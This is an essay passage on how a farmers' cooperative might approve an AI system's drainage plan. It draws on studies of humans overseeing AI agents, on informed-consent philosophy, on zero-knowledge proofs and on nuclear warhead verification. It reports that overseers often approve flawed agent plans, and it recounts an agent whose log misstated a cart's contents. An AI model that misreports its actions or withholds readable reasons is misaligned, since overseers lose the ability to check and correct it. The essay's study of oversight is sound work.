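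The study offers little evidence about tiredness. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, but they had seen their results in between, which may have led them to look harder.

They were more alert right after a visible failure. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task that visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this holds up, the cooperative could rig some rounds to fail, both to keep members alert and to measure how many failures they notice. But the 11 cases come from six people, and the effect might fade so quickly that members would need a rigged failure every few minutes.

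*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. People and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In a pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

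The researchers then designed a display that listed the requirements of a task and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. With 12 participants each, the studies could detect only large effects. The participants also reviewed work an agent had already done, while the cooperative has to decide before the work begins.

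### People approving an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the cooperative's vote. In it, 248 people used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, first presented a step-by-step plan. Half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

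Between 75 and 97 percent of participants trusted the three good plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3 to 27 percent distrusted the three flawed ones. Participants said yes to most plans of either kind, which looked like sound judgement when the plans were good. One participant who found planning hard explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Some of this trust was more reasonable than it appears from the figures. The researchers counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, yet the agent paid the credit card bill correctly in 78 percent of runs where nobody intervened. Trust was more clearly mistaken in the currency exchange task. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the unedited plan never produced the right result. Only 11 to 20 percent of participants who couldn't edit the plan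 distrusted it. An introductory tutorial had explained the format, but participants still had to apply an unfamiliar technical rule to spot the problem.

Editing didn't make people better at telling good plans from bad ones. It slightly improved the currency exchange plan, but it lowered the average ratings of the three good plans from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. If the cooperative's members could rewrite the plan at the meeting, they might fix some mistakes and introduce others, and they would have less attention left for testing it.

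The stakes were low, since participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. More importantly, they could edit the plan but couldn't question the agent about it before deciding whether to trust it. The study therefore shows how readily people approve a plausible plan they have only read, but not whether asking questions would have changed their minds.

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer. Some participants would review a claim all at once, others would check the same evidence in small pieces, and a third group would request the pieces from the system as they went along. All would have the same total time, including any time spent choosing what to request. Comparing the groups would separate the benefit of smaller checks from the benefit of being able to request them. For plans, the researchers could add a few what-if questions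 at the end to find out whether participants who caught more flaws also understood more of what they had approved.

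## How much an approver must understand to give informed consent

Suppose the questioning goes without a mistake and the owner of the orchard votes for the plan. Her own drains are sound, but a crew has to cross her land to reach a neighbor's drain at site 8. She knows that three crews with excavators will repair 12 drains this year, and a zero-knowledge proof has made her nearly certain that the plan respects the list of 20 forbidden pairs. She doesn't know which crew will come, what route the excavators will take, or when. Under the plan, they will drive between her apple trees in the second week of May, when the trees are in blossom.

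Her vote could be consent to any of three things:

- the property she tested, that no two paired sites share a crew;
- the plan under a general description, as the repair of 12 drains by crews who will cross members' fields with excavators;
- the plan in detail, including the route between her trees.

The approver fully understands the property being proved, understands the general description of the plan well enough, and doesn't understand the plan's details at all. The main accounts of informed consent differ on whether her vote counts as informed consent, largely because they differ on which of these three she has to understand.

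### Facts that would change her vote

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding. Millum and Bromwich take this to mean that a person must understand the facts about the proposed act that would incline her to accept or refuse it. Millum and Bromwich attribute a similar view to David Wendler and Christine Grady, who ask which facts bear on the person's interests. The owner's vote meets neither standard, since a ruined apple crop would harm her and she would have voted no had she known of the route. A member whose land the machines never touch, and who cares only about the rule on pairs, would meet both. These results depend on the premise that a person must understand whatever matters to her own decision. That premise makes it hard for any member to tell whether she has understood enough, because the plan may contain something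 she would mind but has never thought of.

But Faden and Beauchamp also allow people to authorize broadly. A patient can authorize a particular procedure or let a doctor act within general guidelines, and in unusual cases can autonomously leave all treatment decisions to the doctor. If the motion lets the board carry out any plan that passes the test on the pairs, the owner has to understand that arrangement instead of the plan. She has to know that the test leaves routes and dates open, and that she takes on some responsibility for what the board does with her permission. If she understands this, her vote meets their standard even though a machine drew up the plan, because on their account consent doesn't depend on where a proposal comes from.

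Millum and Bromwich think that the requirement to understand every relevant fact is too strong. In one of their examples, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and agrees to an experimental injection. His doctor tells him about two risks and warns him that there may be others. There are two more, which no scientist has discovered. They affect Miguel's interests, and knowing about them might have changed his mind, but his consent still seems valid.

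A natural fix is to require Miguel to understand only the relevant facts that his doctor knows. Millum and Bromwich object that this loses the original reason for the requirement, since Miguel's interests don't explain why he should need exactly the facts his doctor happens to have. The fix would also be very demanding in the cooperative. The system has the full plan, so the owner would have to understand every line that might sway her.

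In another version of the case, Miguel is terrified of beards and the head of the study has one. He would have refused had he known, but his consent still seems valid. The example shows that consent can be valid even when the person would have refused had they known more. It is less persuasive about the orchard, because anyone planning work on a fruit farm can guess that the owner cares about blossom.

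### What she permits on her own land

Millum and Bromwich require a person to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. The first two requirements are easy to meet but not trivial. After an evening of questioning the system, a member might think she is voting on whether it passed the test, when she is actually allowing excavators onto her land. Faden and Beauchamp cite a survey in which 21 percent of Americans had no understanding of the term "informed consent". One of the most common answers was that it means letting the doctor do whatever he thinks best.

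The third condition is harder to apply, because any act has countless accurate descriptions. Since consent works by waiving a right, Millum and Bromwich think the person giving it needs to understand only what others may now do to her or her property.

By this standard, the owner can't have consented to the property she tested. Nobody needs her permission to assign two sites to different crews, so she waives no right by agreeing to it. The proof gave her a reason to vote yes, but it is not part of what she permits, and it doesn't help her meet the understanding requirement. To meet that requirement, she must understand that crews may drive machines across her field.

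How exactly she has to understand this depends on what she and the board communicated. In a case that Millum and Bromwich call Big Needle, Vincent agrees to have a needle inserted into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin needle used for drawing blood, but the doctor uses a much wider one. Millum and Bromwich argue that his consent covers what both of them took the word "needle" to mean in that setting. Suppose the motion similarly asks members to grant "access for machines":

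- If the owner takes this to mean any route a machine can use, and the board means the route through the orchard, she has consented to that route, even if she would have refused had she pictured it.
- If she takes it to mean existing farm tracks, and the board means any route, she has consented only to the existing tracks.
- If she means existing tracks and the board means the route through the orchard, they have failed to communicate and she hasn't consented to any crossing.

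But the board hasn't read the plan either. Vincent's doctor knew which needle she would use, while the board can refer to the routes only as "whatever the plan contains." The details are therefore never part of the two sides' shared understanding, and the owner's consent covers only what the general words convey.

If those words don't cover the orchard, a foreman who drives through it in good faith may have done nothing wrong. Millum and Bromwich discuss a woman who says yes when a man asks to borrow her lawn blower, thinking he said "lawn mower". He may take the blower, since he has every reason to think she agreed. But if he had asked her to give it to him, she could reasonably ask for it back when the mistake came to light. The orchard's owner could likewise ask the crew to stop and remove any gravel it had laid.

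The philosopher Tom Walker offers a way to decide which details the owner needs. He says a doctor must make sure that the patient understands the act under the descriptions that call for specific consent (quoted in Dougherty 2020, *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*). Driving an excavator through an orchard in blossom plausibly calls for the owner's specific consent, but sending crew B instead of crew A does not, unless she has barred crew B from her land. Like the choice of crew, most of the plan's details do not call for specific consent.

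The conflict with secrecy is therefore smaller than it looks, because the zero-knowledge proof hides the crew assignment, which the owner doesn't need in order to consent. She needs the route and the dates for her own land. If the system puts these in a separate entry in the hash tree, she can receive that entry and check it against the root in the minutes without learning anything about the rest. A member who has seen her own entry passes Millum and Bromwich's test for the plan's effects on her land, even if she doesn't understand the plan.

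### Consenting to a surprise

One could still hold that by voting for an unread plan, the owner agreed to whatever was in it. In a similar case that Dougherty examines, Taylor asks Cameron for permission to surprise him, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented, although he has almost no idea what Taylor will do. If so, even the modest requirement to grasp a basic description of the act seems possible to meet with almost no understanding.

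Dougherty considers the reply that Cameron has a rough idea of what he is agreeing to. Cameron knows what sort of thing people do as a surprise, and his consent covers that range. If Taylor punches him, he can fairly complain that he never agreed to it. Likewise, members who vote for a drainage plan accept noise, mud and a blocked gate, but they don't agree to let a crew pull down a barn.

The reply is less convincing if the surprise is something Cameron couldn't have imagined. In Dougherty's example, Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm and Cameron's fingers curl by themselves. Dougherty leans toward the view that Cameron didn't consent to this, though it is tempting to think he did. Dougherty finds the arguments closely balanced and endorses the basic requirement only tentatively.

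An AI system may well plan work in a way no farmer has thought of, so this is a practical problem for the cooperative. The members could publish a list of permitted operations, such as digging a trench or re-laying a pipe, and ask the system to prove that its plan uses nothing else. They could then conceive of everything they were agreeing to, even without knowing where each operation would take place.

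Conceiving of an act seems to be enough for consenting to it, because a person can consent while believing that something else will happen. Another of Dougherty's patients is told that a doctor will insert a tube to take cells from his stomach. He wrongly insists that the tube is for taking photographs, but adds that he is happy with either procedure. His consent to the biopsy is valid. Similarly, a member may agree to any plan that uses the listed operations and respects the forbidden pairs, without knowing which one the system has chosen. This is the strongest argument for treating the vote as consent to the plan under a general description.

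### When someone else protects her interests

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that a research participant can give valid consent without comprehending what the researchers must tell her. In his view, the usual requirement treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard and makes researchers solely responsible for participants' comprehension. It would also stop many ethical studies, because participants often confuse the aims of research with those of treatment. As Dougherty quotes him, people need to comprehend only what it means to consent and "a basic description" of what they will undergo. The orchard's owner meets that standard, so her consent is valid if Sreenivasan is right that comprehending the rest is desirable but not required.

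A second argument, as Bromwich (2014) reconstructs it in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, is that people need to understand a study's risks so that they can protect themselves. On this argument, if independent reviewers have found that the study's direct benefits to a participant outweigh its risks to her, then taking part is in her clinical interest whether or not she understands this, so her ignorance does no harm.

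Bromwich replies that few trials meet this condition. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies, which carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. In the few that do meet it, a participant who believes the study serves her own health is right, so she isn't confused in the way that worried Sreenivasan.

The orchard's owner is like a patient who has an extra biopsy for the sake of the data. The machines damage her land to repair somebody else's drain, so the second argument doesn't apply to her, even if the plan is excellent for the cooperative as a whole. It would apply to a member who gains more from his repaired drain than he loses from the damage to his field, provided somebody has checked this, since the proof about the forbidden pairs doesn't show it.

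Sreenivasan also suggested that if a trial's direct benefits outweigh its risks, uninformed consent should be treated the same way as uninformed refusal. Bromwich disagrees, arguing that someone who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may miss a benefit but is not wronged, whereas invalid consent leads others to cross a boundary without permission. This gives the cooperative a reason to keep machines off a member's land when it is doubtful whether her vote covers them.

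In a later lecture, reported by Roger Crisp, Sreenivasan argued from the fact that many jurisdictions let participants in randomized trials decline the standard information. A dying patient may fear, for example, that reading about the risks will put her off a treatment that could help. If respect for her autonomy is the reason to let her decline the information, it can't also require her to understand it. This argument would support approval by a member who could read the whole plan and prefers not to, but not a vote on a plan that the system keeps secret, because the members voting on it haven't declined anything.

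### Risks and alternatives

Dougherty thinks that a basic description isn't enough. In his main example, a refugee is trapped in a partly destroyed shelter, and a medic who doesn't speak his language has three options:

- move him now, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis;
- wait for engineers who can free him safely, with a 10 percent risk that the shelter collapses first and kills him;
- prop up the structure with a beam, which will crush his foot.

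A medic can use gestures only to ask a patient whether she may move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. He knows that she is asking for permission, how to answer, and what she wants to do, so he satisfies all three of Millum and Bromwich's conditions. But Dougherty denies that the gesture alone justifies moving him. On Dougherty's view, valid consent requires a person to be in a good enough position to choose, even if nobody can put him in one. The patient must therefore know about the major risks and benefits and the alternatives. Since he can't, the medic has to do what is best for him.

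By this standard, the owner's vote is not informed consent if all she has is the proof, because she doesn't know about a serious risk to her crop or a slower route along the hedge. This conclusion depends on the premise that she needs a minimum knowledge of consequences and alternatives, whether or not anyone is to blame for her ignorance.

Millum and Bromwich could explain the danger in the refugee's case differently. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), they describe Billy, who has epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window and asks no questions. He may still understand enough to permit the operation. But they think enrolling him would be wrong, because researchers plausibly also have a duty to help people decide well, a duty that is stricter when more is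 at stake.

The two accounts would often lead a doctor to do the same thing, but they differ over whether going ahead would violate the patient's rights or only fall short of good care. This difference is more serious for the cooperative, because doctors have professional duties toward their patients, while a firm that sells planning software may have no comparable duty toward an orchard owner. If the consent requirement is minimal and nobody owes her a duty of care, little protects her from a disastrous vote. Dougherty's requirement therefore fits this setting better.

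This standard is also easier to meet than it sounds. Dougherty allows a person to accept a side effect whose nature she can't grasp, as long as she knows that it exists and roughly how likely and how bad it is. A zero-knowledge proof can establish the size of a risk without revealing the details. The system could prove, for instance, that no member would lose more than 2 percent of the year's crop under a damage model the members chose. The board could separately tell a member that a route along the hedge would add three weeks to the work. She would then know how much she stood to lose and what the alternative was, without learning the plan's route. The bound would cover only the harms in the model.

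The proofs about crew pairs and crop damage reveal equally little about why their claims are true. On Dougherty's account, only the proof about crop damage helps the owner give informed consent, because it concerns something she has to know before she agrees.

### Knowing when to withdraw

None of these accounts requires the owner to understand why the plan respects the list. One argument for such a requirement starts from the fact that people can usually change their minds. The Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out ethical principles for medical research, requires researchers to inform participants of their right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. Repairing drains also takes months, so the members' consent has to last while circumstances change. The argument goes as follows:

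1. Consent to continuing work is valid only if the person can withdraw it.
2. She can withdraw it in a meaningful way only if she can tell when she has reason to.
3. She has reason to withdraw when the plan no longer fits the facts it was based on.
4. She can recognize this only if she understands why the plan works.

The third and fourth steps are somewhat convincing. If the cooperative adds a pair to the list in June, a member who has only the proof can't tell whether the addition breaks the plan. She could demand a halt after every addition, but 28 of the 46 possible additions are harmless, so if all were equally likely, about 61 percent of the halts would be unnecessary.

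The second step is weaker. A participant has the right to leave a drug trial for a bad reason or for no reason. Millum and Bromwich distinguish between understanding enough to give valid consent and understanding enough to decide well, and being able to choose a good moment to withdraw seems to be part of deciding well. The owner still needs to know how to withdraw and whom to tell.

Monitoring can be tested too, which the fourth step does not take into account. Suppose the clerk publishes the current list every Monday. The system then commits to the current plan and proves that the plan respects the list. If no proof succeeds by evening, the machines stay parked on Tuesday. This way, the members find out that the plan has failed without understanding why it worked. The small district needs 212 rounds a week instead of 135 to keep the chance that a bad plan passes in any of 52 weeks below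 one in a thousand.

The members can also test the alarm by adding all six pairs among sites 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a practice list. Those four sites would need four different crews, so no plan with three crews can satisfy the list. The members can work this out without knowing anything about the system's plan. If the machines still go out on Tuesday, the cooperative's procedure is faulty.

Monitoring answers the argument for every claim the members have written down, but it doesn't help with changes that defeat a claim's purpose while leaving the claim true. Suppose the plan keeps machines out of the orchard from May 1 to May 20, and the system proves every week that it still does. After a warm winter, the trees blossom in mid-April, and the excavators arrive as scheduled while the trees are in bloom. Somebody who knew why the plan had those dates would see the problem. The owner would see it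 too if she had been told when the machines were coming, because she can look at her trees. She needs to know what will happen on her land and what the dates are meant to protect, but not why the crews never clash.

A warning is also useful only while the work can still be stopped. Millum and Bromwich note that some valid consent can't be withdrawn, as when a person has transferred property, while other consent can be withdrawn only up to a certain point or while the act is under way. Changing one's mind doesn't show that the original consent was invalid. If a crew has already opened a trench, leaving it open may do more damage than finishing the job, so the members should require the weekly proof before the machines arrive at a site.

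### How much do research participants understand?

Medicine has long dealt with people consenting to things they only partly understand. Millum and Bromwich report a 2001 study by Joffe and colleagues of US cancer patients in a range of clinical trials. Twenty-nine percent wrongly agreed that their trial's treatment had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Sixty-four percent did not recognize that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

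If valid consent requires people to understand all such facts, many of these patients didn't give it. Millum and Bromwich note that research has continued much as before, and they think this may be justified. Their account requires only that patients know what the researchers will do to them, and these patients may have known that. The figures are more worrying on Dougherty's account, under which someone unaware of a major additional risk may not have given valid consent.

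Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on what people must understand to give valid consent to taking part in a biobank, which stores tissue and data for research. In *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"* (2019), they tested the panel's standard by showing it data from a national online survey. According to a commentary by Wieten, Blythe and Magnus, survey participants were randomly assigned a simplified or a traditional consent form and then took a quiz. Whenever they got an item wrong, they reread the relevant section and answered another question about it.

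Even after this second chance, a third of potential participants didn't understand everything the panel had called essential. For several items, more than 30 percent of the panelists were then unwilling to exclude people who hadn't understood them. This could mean that the panel had required too much, or that experts lower their standards when the standards become inconvenient. Arithmetic gives the first explanation some support. If a list had 12 items and each person had an independent 97 percent chance of understanding each one, 31 percent of people would still miss at least one.

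*Informed Consent Requires Understanding* (2019) argues that complete disclosure is not enough for informed consent, and asks whether clinics should set a minimum level of comprehension, as some have proposed for research.

Better explanations can improve understanding. Katie Mantell reports on a study in Haiti, led by Daniel Fitzgerald of Cornell University, in which a Haitian social worker gave some participants in-depth explanations, with visual props for the main points. Of these participants, 80 percent passed a comprehension test, more than in the comparison group. Fitzgerald concluded that a single meeting between researcher and volunteer might not be enough. Because the explanations differed in several ways at once, the result doesn't show how much being able to ask questions helped.

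Sending every member the complete plan would probably leave most of them no better informed than the proof did. Millum and Bromwich observe that consent forms tend to be very long, are harder to read than guidelines recommend, and look like the terms and conditions that most people accept without reading.

The cooperative can learn something from the biobank survey, where the questions went in the opposite direction. The members question the system to find out whether a claim about the plan is true. The researchers questioned the participants to find out whether they had understood. A member can do the first perfectly and learn nothing about what will happen to her field. If the cooperative wants its members to understand what they approve, somebody has to put questions to them as well:

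- What will cross your land, and when?
- How much could you lose?
- What happens if the plan is rejected?
- How can you stop the work once it has started?

A member who gets a question wrong could hear the explanation again and answer a new question on the same point, as in the survey. This would take a few minutes and would test the understanding she needs to consent better than another hundred rounds with the locked boxes.

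The cooperative would also have to decide what to do about a member who keeps failing the comprehension test. Someone excluded from a biobank is no worse off than before, but if the orchard's owner were excluded from the vote, excavators could enter her land without her having a say. It would make more sense to treat her failure as a reason not to approve the plan, and to keep the machines off her land until somebody has explained to her what they will do there.

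## Reasons withheld and reasons beyond the approver's grasp

Comprehension questions show what a member has understood, but not whether anyone has withheld something from her. After 135 rounds with the locked boxes, a member of the 12-site district doesn't know why the plan respects the list, although one sentence from the system would explain it. After the test with the two maps, she also doesn't know why the maps differ, but in that case the system may have no reason that she could understand.

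### A hidden reason and a missing one

The witness in the crew protocol is a 12-line list that a member could check in a few minutes if the system showed it to her.

In the map protocol, there is sometimes a short reason why the maps differ. For example, a star has a site with three lines and a chain does not. But nobody has found a kind of short written proof that works for every pair of different maps. An honest system's only evidence that two maps differ might be that it tried every renaming and none made them match. There are 479,001,600 renamings for 12 sites, and for 2,000 sites the number has more than 5,700 digits. If a member asked such a system why the maps differ, it could give no other reason.

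An AI system that proposes a plan may have a short, readable explanation that it or its makers keep secret, or it may have found the plan by comparing millions of combinations in a way no person could follow. In both cases the approver is convinced without knowing the reasons, but disclosing the explanation could change that only in the first case.

Zero knowledge concerns secrecy, because it limits what the prover's messages allow the verifier to compute. A system may disclose all its reasons without anyone being able to follow them, as with the fourteen million lines of verified code for Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a file can convey much knowledge in the cryptographer's sense, since a program can search it and reuse its parts. People fail to understand it because of its length and form, which are unrelated to zero knowledge.

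It can be hard for members to tell which kind of system they have. Passing the crew protocol is strong evidence that the system has an assignment, so the better the questioning goes, the surer a member can be that the system is withholding something she could read. But questioning can't establish that a system has no readable reason, because a system that has one can always answer as if it didn't. If a firm says that its system's reasons are too complicated for people, the members need another check, such as giving the material to somebody who will try to simplify it. This sometimes works, as mathematicians showed when they wrote a readable paper from AxiomProver's code.

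### Disclosure as a limit on control

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, argue that the purpose of disclosing facts to someone whose consent is sought is something other than making that person understand them. They imagine a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. One researcher knows about A and B, discloses both, and warns that there may be others. Another knows about A, B and C, but discloses only A and B, with the same warning. Neither could have known about D.

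The two volunteers hear the same words and understand them equally well, but only the one whose researcher told him everything she knew seems to have given valid consent. Bromwich and Millum conclude that the problem in the other case is control. By withholding risk C, the researcher decided what the volunteer could consider, and so took over part of his decision.

Bromwich and Millum call it fraudulent disclosure when somebody asking for permission voluntarily withholds or misrepresents a fact that she knows, and that she has reason to believe would count for or against the other person's decision. She doesn't have to mean any harm. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. They didn't mention cancer, partly because they feared that the word would cause needless anxiety. Bromwich and Millum reply that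 this fear is evidence that knowing about the cancer cells might have led patients to refuse.

In their 2021 paper, Millum and Bromwich give three conditions. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if and only if

- she knows it,
- she has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision, and
- she judges that he would reasonably expect to be told.

The last condition is needed because leaving out a risk can mislead people. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a spinal headache. A patient who hears a list of risks that omits the headache will conclude that he needn't worry about one.

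Suppose crew B broke a water pipe at site 5 last year. The owner wrote to the board that he would rather wait another year than have crew B back, and the board gave his letter to the system. The plan sends crew B to site 5 anyway. After 135 successful rounds, the owner votes yes. He knows that a crew will dig on his land, that the board is asking for his permission, and how to refuse it, so he meets Millum and Bromwich's requirement for understanding. But the system has both the assignment and his letter, and having written to the board, he could reasonably expect a warning. The disclosure is therefore inadequate, even though the proof is sound and its conclusion true.

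The board, which asks for the vote, might reply that it has never seen the assignment. Bromwich and Millum agree that nobody can control a decision by withholding a fact she doesn't know. A researcher who doesn't know a drug's risks because she hasn't kept up with the journals fails in a professional duty, but her disclosure isn't fraudulent. They make an exception for willful ignorance, where she chooses not to learn something because she would then have to disclose it. In that case she does exercise illegitimate control. The board is in the same position if it could have had the assignment but asked for a zero-knowledge proof so that it would have nothing to tell the owner of site 5. If the firm refused to show the assignment to anyone, the board is less to blame, but the firm can't claim ignorance.

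### Announcing that something is secret

The board could announce before the questioning that all crew assignments will remain sealed. The owner of site 5 would then know that silence about crew B is no evidence either way about which crew he will get. Each crew has four of the 12 sites, so as far as he can tell there is a one in three chance that crew B will come. He can vote no if he finds that too high.

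Bromwich and Millum discuss a similar case. A man whose partner was unfaithful has vowed not to support the work of adulterers and asks a researcher whether she or her colleague has ever cheated. Her answer would affect his decision, so she has some duty to give it. But her colleague's right to privacy can outweigh this duty. She may then withhold the answer, as long as she clearly says so. The man has to decide for himself whether he can make a sensible choice without it.

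Announcing that information will be withheld isn't always enough. In another example, a researcher signs a lucrative contract not to disclose a drug's risks, then tells volunteers about the contract and lets them decide whether to take part. Bromwich and Millum, who give the example, think she was not permitted to sign it, because she already had a duty to disclose those risks. The example also bears on the condition about reasonable expectations, which makes more sense if it refers to what volunteers are entitled to expect. If it referred only to what they predict, she could escape her duty by announcing that she would say nothing.

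The firm may be justified in withholding the full list of 12 crew assignments to protect its planning methods from rivals, but it should still tell the owner of site 5 which crew will come to his farm. That one assignment reveals very little about the method, and anyone driving past will be able to see the crew at work.

### Disclosure that nobody can follow

Disclosing the facts is not always enough either. If a researcher explains a study in English to a volunteer who she knows speaks only Spanish, Bromwich and Millum consider his consent as invalid as if she had told him nothing. They reach the same conclusion about Tiffani, who has Parkinson's disease and worries about making her symptoms worse. A researcher warns her in technical language that a drug may affect her heart, and she can't tell whether the study is safe. The researcher has to give her a fair opportunity to understand.

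By this standard, the system can't satisfy the orchard's owner by printing the whole plan with her dates somewhere in the middle. Bromwich and Millum cite F. J. Ingelfinger's 1972 warning that an investigator could extract consent by overwhelming people with information. A system that can write ten thousand pages in an afternoon could do this far more easily than a doctor.

The case is different when nobody could make the reasons simpler. In the 2021 paper, Millum and Bromwich object to using methods known to fail "when alternatives are available to us". But a system that found its plan by a huge search may have no shorter explanation of why the plan works. Sending a member the long record doesn't give the system control over her, because it has no clearer version to withhold. It can tell her that nobody has managed to follow the record and let her decide whether to approve the plan anyway,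 much as a researcher warns that a drug may have unknown risks.

Sincere disclosure can be adequate even if nobody understands it, although this is an inference from their account. The 2013 paper is stricter, since it objects to giving information in a form that the listener probably can't understand, and doesn't mention whether a clearer form is available. But both papers explain the wrong as illegitimate control, and there seems to be no such control when no clearer form exists.

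One limit of this defense is that a plan's consequences may be easy to state even when the reasons for it are not. The system may be unable to explain why its assignment of 4,000 sites avoids every clash, but it can still tell the orchard's owner that excavators will arrive in the second week of May.

A capable system also has fewer excuses for being unclear. Bromwich and Millum describe a doctor who learns at a conference how often patients confuse research with treatment, but keeps enrolling patients the same way. They argue that her knowledge gives her a new power over her patients' decisions, so she must change how she explains studies to them. A system that can predict which parts of a plan each member will misread has much more of this power, and should use its predictions to correct the misunderstandings.

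### Disclosing what the decision needs

In *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice* (2010), Chwang's pragmatic criterion is that the facts a person must be told for consent to be valid are those that might affect the decision to consent. He finds the idea in *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 US court ruling about a patient whose surgeon hadn't told him of important risks. Under this criterion, a doctor treating mild dehydration may use whichever bag of fluid is closer, normal saline or lactated Ringer's solution, without telling the patient about the other. As far as anyone knows, the two are about equally good, so the choice between them has no bearing on whether the patient should accept treatment.

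Chwang uses the criterion only to show what may be left out, and doesn't claim that everything relevant must be disclosed. A fact can also be relevant without changing the decision by itself. Someone might accept an operation if they knew only its side effects or only its cost, but refuse it if they knew both.

For most members, it makes no difference which crew comes. Many also won't care how the system found its assignment, once they know that it respects the list. By Chwang's criterion, the system can keep both secret without invalidating their consent. This is a good defense of the crew protocol for members who care only about the list.

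The criterion doesn't settle the case of site 5. Knowing about crew B would change the owner's vote, so the criterion doesn't excuse the system from telling him, but it doesn't require the system to tell him either. We need Bromwich and Millum's account to establish that requirement. Why the plan works can also be relevant to some members. A member who learned that 18 of the 46 possible additions to the list would break the plan might prefer a sturdier one, even though the current plan passed every test.

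If the reasons are beyond anyone's grasp, their content can't affect a member's decision, so leaving them out wouldn't invalidate her consent. But the fact that nobody has followed them might well affect her decision. In a parallel case from medicine, Chwang accepts for the sake of argument that researchers may have to tell a patient that he would be taking part in research, because he may not want to, even if his treatment would be exactly the same outside it. A member could likewise object to approving a plan that no person can explain, even if every claim she has tested is true. The board should at least tell her that no person can explain it.

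Facts can also be worth disclosing for reasons unrelated to valid consent. Chwang gives the example of a patient who will share a hospital room with three others. Knowing this may not change his mind about the operation, but he would like to bring earplugs. Similarly, a beekeeper near site 11 might vote for the plan whatever its dates and still need to know when to move her hives.

Chwang also considers consent that people give in advance to a range of cases. Truog and colleagues had proposed that some low-risk trials could leave out certain details if the hospital told patients about this policy beforehand, so they could ask for more information or go elsewhere. Chwang points out that ordinary consent is always somewhat like this. If I let you cross my land tomorrow, I agree a day early and don't specify your exact path. The cooperative could likewise adopt a rule at its annual meeting that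 crew assignments stay sealed. Members may forget the rule or change their minds, so the board should remind them before each vote.

### How to inspect a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear arms control has produced a detailed proposal for secrecy that both sides agree to in advance. Past treaties focused on missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count. To check stored warheads or verify their destruction, inspectors would have to confirm that each object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. Earlier proposals relied on electronic devices that would measure the warhead and show only a green or red light. But the host country would have to trust that the device didn't leak secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

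Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that never measures the secret information in the first place. They had explained the idea two years earlier with a game of marbles, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without revealing the number:

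1. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in each pair contain the same large, random number of marbles.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets, and accepts if the totals are equal.

If the bags differ, Alice can succeed only by preparing one unequal pair that makes up for the difference and hoping that Bob leaves it until last. This works at most one time in ten, so six repetitions reduce her chance to one in a million.

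For warheads, neutron detectors replace the buckets. The host prepares a set of detectors for each item, out of the inspector's sight. He gives each detector a starting count chosen so that all of them will reach the same total after neutrons pass through a genuine warhead. The inspector then randomly assigns the sets to the items. A genuine item produces a flat image with some random noise, which the inspector could have generated herself. A fake produces a visible pattern unless the host prepared a false set to match it and the inspector happens to pair them.

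Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, consider a host who presents 25 items for comparison with a reference item and tries to hide one fake among them. The host has a 96 percent chance of being caught, because in 25 cases out of 26 the inspector will give the false set meant for the fake to one of the other 25 items.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel hidden under a hood. One arrangement was identical to the reference, and four were different. The detector readings were flat for the identical arrangement and showed clear deviations for three of the others. The fourth, which had an aluminum cube in place of a steel one, caused a deviation that chance alone would match or exceed about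 1.3 percent of the time, so whether it counted as a fake would depend on the threshold the parties had agreed on. The experiment used no nuclear material and tested the objects from only one angle and at one neutron energy.

Other methods may reveal a little. With the method in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors can at most determine the combined mass and composition of the warhead and a filter that masks it, which gives them an upper limit for the warhead alone. The researchers argue that one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make this limit useless. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* reports that researchers haven't fully worked out an optimal protocol, despite decades of effort.

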